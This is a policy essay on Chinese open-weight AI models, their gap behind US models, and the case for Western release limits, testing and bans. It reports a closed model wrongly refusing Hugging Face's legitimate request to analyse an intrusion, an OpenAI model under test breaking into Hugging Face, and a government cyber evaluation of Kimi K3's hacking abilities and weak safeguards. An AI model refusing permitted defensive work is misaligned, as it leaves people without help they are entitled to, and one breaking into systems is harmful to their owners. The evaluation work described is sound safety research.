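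### State strategy or business choice?

The Chinese government benefits from open release, but that does not mean it started the practice. Open models give Chinese ministries and banks something they can run offline, and they spread Chinese technology in developing countries, where American companies charge for access. Some analysts treat open release as national policy. *Two Loops* (2026), a report by the USCC, which advises Congress, describes China as having organised itself around open development and rapid deployment, and Cheung and Wang call Beijing's support for open weights "a calculated strategy". But DeepSeek achieved its early success with little or no direct state support, and Meinhardt and colleagues find that the state has mostly helped indirectly, for example by training engineers and building computing centres, rather than by subsidising open models.

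Alibaba is the best test of whether official rhetoric or commercial interest decides what companies release, because in its case the two have conflicted. Xi Jinping called for open source and openness in July 2026. Four months later Alibaba launched its best model closed, and ByteDance has never had to open Doubao. Leaders of Chinese labs told Graylin and colleagues that the government had not pressed them to close their weights, and they described Alibaba's closed models as a business decision. Webster, an outside observer, reaches the same view. Alibaba owns China's largest cloud business, so it has more machines to serve customers and other services to sell them, and its smaller open models already attract users. It therefore gives up much more by publishing its best model than a start-up without a cloud business would.

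The state influences releases mainly through its power to block them. Webster argues that Beijing could stop any of these releases, by law or otherwise, but has so far judged the risk acceptable. Beijing is not known to have forced a company to publish a model that the company would rather sell.

DeepSeek fits the commercial explanation least well. Graylin and colleagues write that it is now partly state-owned, has no conventional business model, and derives its value from its standing as a national champion. Liang told investors that DeepSeek would probably keep its most advanced models open, according to The Standard's *Founder says DeepSeek prioritises AGI over profit*. It could keep releasing weights when Moonshot or Zhipu, which have shareholders to satisfy, would stop. Their decisions depend largely on chips. If Huawei's new clusters give them enough computing power to serve their own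 customers, they will have the same reason as Alibaba to keep their best models to themselves.

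## Does China's openness defeat the case for Western release limits?

Opponents of limits on publishing weights often argue that China makes such limits pointless. The argument goes like this:

1. Chinese companies publish models close to the frontier, meaning the most capable models available anywhere.
2. A Western limit would not bind those companies.
3. A limit would therefore leave the danger in place, while handing users and influence to China.

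China's openness is a strong argument against a limit meant to keep a capability from the public permanently. It is a weaker argument against a limit meant to delay a release while defenders prepare, because Chinese open models still trail the best American models by some months.

### Who makes the argument

In November 2024, when the ENFORCE Act was before Congress, Just Security warned that limiting American open models would be "disastrous for the country's national security" and would give rival countries much of the world market. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*, from August 2026, likewise argues that shutting down American open releases would probably not slow China, and would steer everyone else towards Chinese models.

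The best-known recent text is Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, an industry letter dated 24 July 2026. Its signatories asked policymakers to avoid "premature restrictions on open models that stifle competition or drive innovation overseas". The letter does not mention China, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, it appeared four days after reports that the Trump administration was reviving a push to ban Chinese models. None of the first 25 signatories sold access to a closed frontier model, and some, such as Nvidia, profit when other people run open ones. OpenAI and Google, which sell closed models, signed later, and by 3 August the letter had more than 270 signatories.

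### How far behind are Chinese open models?

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones range from about two months to ten, depending on the models and the tests. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and has never been less than four. CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in an April 2026 evaluation.

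The newest figures for the lag are lower. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days from when a publicly available closed model first matched an open model's score to when the open model's weights were released. Kimi K3 was 95 days behind and K3.1 Pro was 64. The lag keeps growing until someone releases a better open model, so by 3 December K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind.

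Some of this closeness may come from training for the tests. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months on benchmarks with private ones. The results for Chinese models alone were much the same. According to the paper, the gap on real work is probably larger still, though outside companies sometimes host open models badly, which makes the models look worse than they are. Raschka adds that American labs may reach a given score in private well before they release anything.

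Six months is a reasonable middle estimate of the gap, and Webster describes it as the consensus in Silicon Valley. Chinese companies therefore do publish models close to the frontier, but a general score is weak evidence of whether a model is dangerous.

### What the US–UK evaluation of Kimi K3 found

Cyberattacks are the danger governments have measured best. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that the best open models were four to seven months behind closed ones at hacking tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

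AISI and CAISI then tested Kimi K3 together and published their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) four days before Moonshot released the weights. In one test, they gave the model 41 known flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine and asked it to turn them into working attacks. The other test used a simulated company network of about 20 machines. Breaking all the way through the network requires 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours.

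| Result | Kimi K3 | Most cyber-capable US models |
|---|---|---|
| Browser flaws used to run the attacker's own code, out of 41 | 0 | 20 on average |
| Average step reached in the 32-step network attack | 17 | 28.5 |
| Complete network attacks in ten attempts | 1 | 6 and 7 for the best two |

K3 did much worse than the American models but better than GLM-5.2, previously the best open model at hacking, which reached step 11 on average. K3 completed the whole attack once, which shows that it can break into a small, badly defended network on its own after someone gives it a way in. The simulated network had no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so a well-run company would be a harder target.

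The evaluators also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. They had switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, but the public versions have them on. An attacker who cannot get round those safeguards may therefore get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model. Attacks using open models can also be cheap. AISI estimated that a full-length attempt on the same network cost about $85 with Anthropic's Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro did not get as far.

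These results have already aged, since K3.1 Pro far outscored its predecessor on Moonshot's own hacking test.

### What a six-month delay is worth

Suppose an American lab finishes a model on 1 January that is much better at hacking than any model the public can download, and that Chinese open models are six months behind.

- Without a limit, the lab publishes the weights on 1 January. From that day anyone can remove the safeguards and use the model unobserved.
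- With a limit, the lab sells monitored access from 1 January. Around 1 July, a Chinese company publishes a model that is about as good.

The limit has delayed wide access by six months but not prevented it. If downloadable models trail closed ones by the 64 days that Raschka measured for K3.1 Pro, one matches the lab's model by early March. If the gap is ten months, that happens in November. A standing limit would keep repeating this delay, so the best downloadable model would stay some months behind the best closed one for as long as the gap lasted.

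A release limit delays access to a capability only if the American model is ahead of every Chinese open one. Amazon Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, was not. When Amazon published its weights on 1 December, K3.1 Pro had been available for four weeks and scored higher on Raschka's index. Blocking Ergo would have withheld very little, unless it had an ability that the index does not measure. The American models that are ahead are already closed, because their developers prefer to sell access. At present, a limit on frontier releases would mostly forbid releases that no company plans, though it would matter if a leading lab decided to publish its weights.

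The six-month gap also depends partly on American labs keeping their best models closed. If one of them published a frontier model's weights, Chinese companies could start building on them the same day, and the gap would shrink.

The value of the delay depends on how people use it, and in cybersecurity they can do a lot with it. AISI describes the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can find and fix flaws before attackers get similar tools without safeguards. Anthropic gave early access to its Mythos model only to organisations it trusted, so that they could strengthen their defences. A few months is long enough to fix flaws in a browser, but probably not in every old machine in a hospital.

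Biology is a harder case. Anthropic worries that a capable model could help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while building a defence would take years even in the best case. A six-month delay would usefully postpone the danger but would not leave enough time to finish that defence. It would need to be followed by a measure that includes China and keeps such models from being published at all.

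The delay also has a drawback for defenders. The signatories of the industry letter argue that defenders need models as capable as the attackers', and an incident in July 2026 supports them. After an OpenAI model under test broke into Hugging Face, the site asked a closed American model to help analyse the intrusion, but the model misclassified the request as attempted hacking and refused. Hugging Face then did the work with GLM-5.2 on its own machines, according to Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models*. The incident is good evidence that defenders need capable open models, but not that they need frontier weights on the first day, because GLM-5.2 was months behind the frontier and still did the job.

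### Would Beijing stop a release?

American and European release limits would not apply to what Moonshot publishes in China. But the Chinese government could stop those releases, so the claim that nothing would bind Chinese companies depends on the government continuing to allow them.

Webster considers what might lead Chinese officials to restrict open releases. He doubts that fear of dissidents would, because officials already control the domestic internet tightly and running a top model takes expensive hardware. A cyber threat to China's own systems is a more plausible reason. A Chinese model as good at hacking as Mythos could help criminals or foreign adversaries attack Chinese infrastructure, and if one caused a disaster abroad, China would face recriminations like those over Covid. But he notes that China's systems were already vulnerable and that an attacker needs skill and computing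 power as well as a model, so officials might not think one more release changes the risk much.

A demonstration that a model could help design a pathogen might alarm China's leaders more. Even then, they could let companies keep publishing models but order them to filter training data or train the models to refuse dangerous requests, though users can remove the refusals.

Webster suggests that being behind makes Beijing more relaxed. If a new kind of danger appears, American labs will probably encounter it first, and Chinese officials will have some months to block or modify their own companies' next releases. Filings under the October export rules would notify them of very large releases but, judging by the current form, would not include safety test results. Officials would therefore have to learn of the danger from another source, such as American and British test results. This gives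 the American and British governments a reason to keep publishing those results.

None of this makes a Chinese limit likely soon. Three months after K3 came out, the ministry promised automatic licences for open-source releases. A Western government planning a limit today should assume the Chinese releases will continue.

### Would a limit hand users to China?

Chinese models are gaining users even without Western release limits. Just Security reports that they made up 41% of downloads on Hugging Face over the year to August 2026, and that Alibaba's Qwen family had more than 200,000 derivatives. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the House's China committee, found that American businesses already use Chinese open models widely and that the United States has no competitive open alternative at the same price and performance. American companies were free to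 publish throughout this period, but lost ground because they kept their best models closed or did not build good open ones.

A broad limit would make this worse, but one that applied only to models more capable than the world's best open model would not necessarily do so. American companies could still publish anything up to the Chinese level, which is more than they publish now, and small models, which account for most downloads, would be unaffected. A limit fixed at a certain amount of compute would do more damage, because it would stay in force after Chinese companies had passed it.

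Sharma thinks influence comes less from the weights than from the products and support around them. A country that has downloaded a model can keep it forever, but it will want the next version, and it may come to rely on Chinese clouds, chips and trained engineers. For now, Sharma writes, the dependence is shallow, and a ministry could move to an American model next quarter. Western developers could therefore recover from a few months' disadvantage today, though this may become harder.

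### Anthropic's position

Anthropic did not sign the industry letter. Three days later, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set out the company's view (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*). Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models and that those without dangerous capabilities are a public good. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful models than the United States and use them for military dominance or repression. That danger is the same whether or not the government publishes the weights. His second fear is misuse, and he thinks open weights may carry more risk of it because nobody can monitor or withdraw them.

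He proposes keeping powerful chips and chipmaking equipment out of China, stopping industrial-scale distillation, and requiring safety tests of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest in these proposals, though they have to be judged by what they would do. It sells access to closed models, Kimi K3 competes with them at a lower price, and the first two measures would slow its Chinese rivals. Just Security calls Anthropic's position an indirect way of eliminating its main open competitors. Amodei denies that the goal is to protect American companies, and mandatory testing would burden Anthropic too.

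Chip controls would help a release limit if they widened the West's lead, because each extra month of lead adds a month of delay. The Commerce Department tightened the controls in November 2026 with a rule covering remote access to advanced chips, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). But the shortage of chips is the best-documented reason why Chinese start-ups publish their weights. Tighter controls would probably weaken and delay Chinese models while giving their developers more reason to keep them open. The effect may also not last, since Elly Rostoum of CEPA, a think tank, expects restrictions on chip sales to gain only a few years.

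### The distillation dispute

Distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, could explain why Chinese models are so close to American ones. It takes much less computing power than training from scratch. Amodei says the method cannot put China ahead but can bring it within a few months of the American frontier. If so, keeping weights private only partly protects a lead, since anyone who can buy a model's outputs can train on them.

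After K3 appeared, US officials accused Moonshot of illegally using outputs from Anthropic's Fable 5. Moonshot denied distilling K3 from other models. This accusation looks weak because Fable 5 came out in June, about five weeks before K3 went on sale, and the researcher Nathan Lambert concluded that this was probably too late to have affected K3. Chinese companies may still have distilled earlier models. The House committees go much further, finding that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

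The signatories of the industry letter defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted legal remedies for unlawful extraction. Anthropic has meanwhile tried to prevent such extraction by technical means. Zhou (2026) reports in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that Anthropic said in October 2026 that new measures had cut the reasoning text outsiders could extract from its models by 90 to 99%, and that it had banned tens of thousands of accounts. If Chinese progress has depended mainly on distillation, Chinese releases over the next year should fall further behind Western models.

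### Banning Chinese models is a different policy

A release limit restrains a country's own developers to keep a capability from anyone in the world who might misuse it, while a ban on using Chinese models restrains the country's own users. Such a ban might protect those users from hidden flaws or dependence on a foreign supplier, or protect domestic companies from competition, but it does not keep the weights from an attacker. As Amodei puts it, "bad actors are unlikely to be legitimate US businesses".

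China's openness is therefore an objection to limiting American releases, since Moonshot will publish anyway, but not to keeping Moonshot's models out of the Pentagon. The case against a wider ban is that businesses would lose cheap models and researchers would lose the chance to examine them. The Open Source Initiative's *Openness Made All of This Possible* argues that restrictions would make the models opaque to Americans while leaving them available to everyone else.

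In July 2026 officials floated several measures, including emergency economic powers, sanctions and liability for American companies that host Chinese models. Zhou reports that by mid-October the administration had neither imposed a general ban nor put the developers on the Entity List, which restricts American exports to named organisations. According to Sharma, every restriction so far works through the government's own purchasing, such as Congress's order in the December 2025 defence bill to remove DeepSeek's models from Pentagon systems. Sharma doubts that a ban on downloading Chinese models would be lawful.

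Two pending bills would extend the purchasing rules. The China FIREWALL Act, introduced on 1 October, would bar federal agencies from buying Chinese models or software that relies on them. The Senate's defence bill for 2027 would bar the Pentagon from using models from ten Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, Zhipu and Alibaba, or models substantially derived from them. As of mid-October, the Senate bill had passed only the Senate Armed Services Committee, while the full House had passed its own version (Cooper and Burke 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate*). The rule on derivatives would be hard to enforce because a contractor may not know which model a supplier fine-tuned.

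### Safety tests as a condition of sale

Just Security proposes letting any model, foreign or American, into the American market if it passes tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons and escape from human control. Regulators could withdraw approval if later tests found a problem. China already screens models before companies offer them to the public there, mainly for political content, so it could hardly object to the principle of screening models before release.

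K3's release shows that there could be time to test a model before its weights come out. American and British evaluators published their results a week after K3 went on sale, before its weights were released. Their evaluation was preliminary and covered only hacking, and they had no power over the release. Under Just Security's proposal, a failed test would have kept American cloud companies from selling K3. Moonshot wants a share of those companies' revenue, so it would have had a reason to fix the model or hold it back.

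That reason is strongest for companies that need American customers. DeepSeek, which cares less about profit, might publish anyway, and a criminal elsewhere could download a model that had failed every test. For American developers, the same rule could work as a release limit, because they would have to pass the tests before publishing. It would be better than a compute threshold in one respect, since it would stop only models that testers had found dangerous. But the rule would still be unilateral, and Amodei concedes that testing would be effective only if it were global and the Chinese government took part.

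### Prospects for a joint limit

The two governments planned a dialogue on AI for September 2026, and Just Security suggested inviting China to help build a neutral international testing agency. No agreement on publishing weights has become public. Rostoum proposes starting with agreed red lines on catastrophic capabilities, crisis hotlines and channels for reporting incidents.

Biological weapons are the most promising subject for a joint limit. Amodei and Rostoum disagree about chip controls, but both think Beijing has its own reasons to fear a pathogen that nobody can contain. Malicious code is another possibility, since China's draft rules would already prohibit exporting AI that writes and mutates it autonomously. A joint limit on models with one or two such abilities would require much less of China than a limit on all large models, which would deprive its start-ups of their main way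 of reaching foreign customers.

Such an agreement would be easier to monitor than most arms control because anyone can see when a company publishes weights, whereas governments can hide a training run. But a violation would be visible only once it was too late to reverse, so each side would want to see the other's test results before release. The agreement would eventually have to include developers in third countries.
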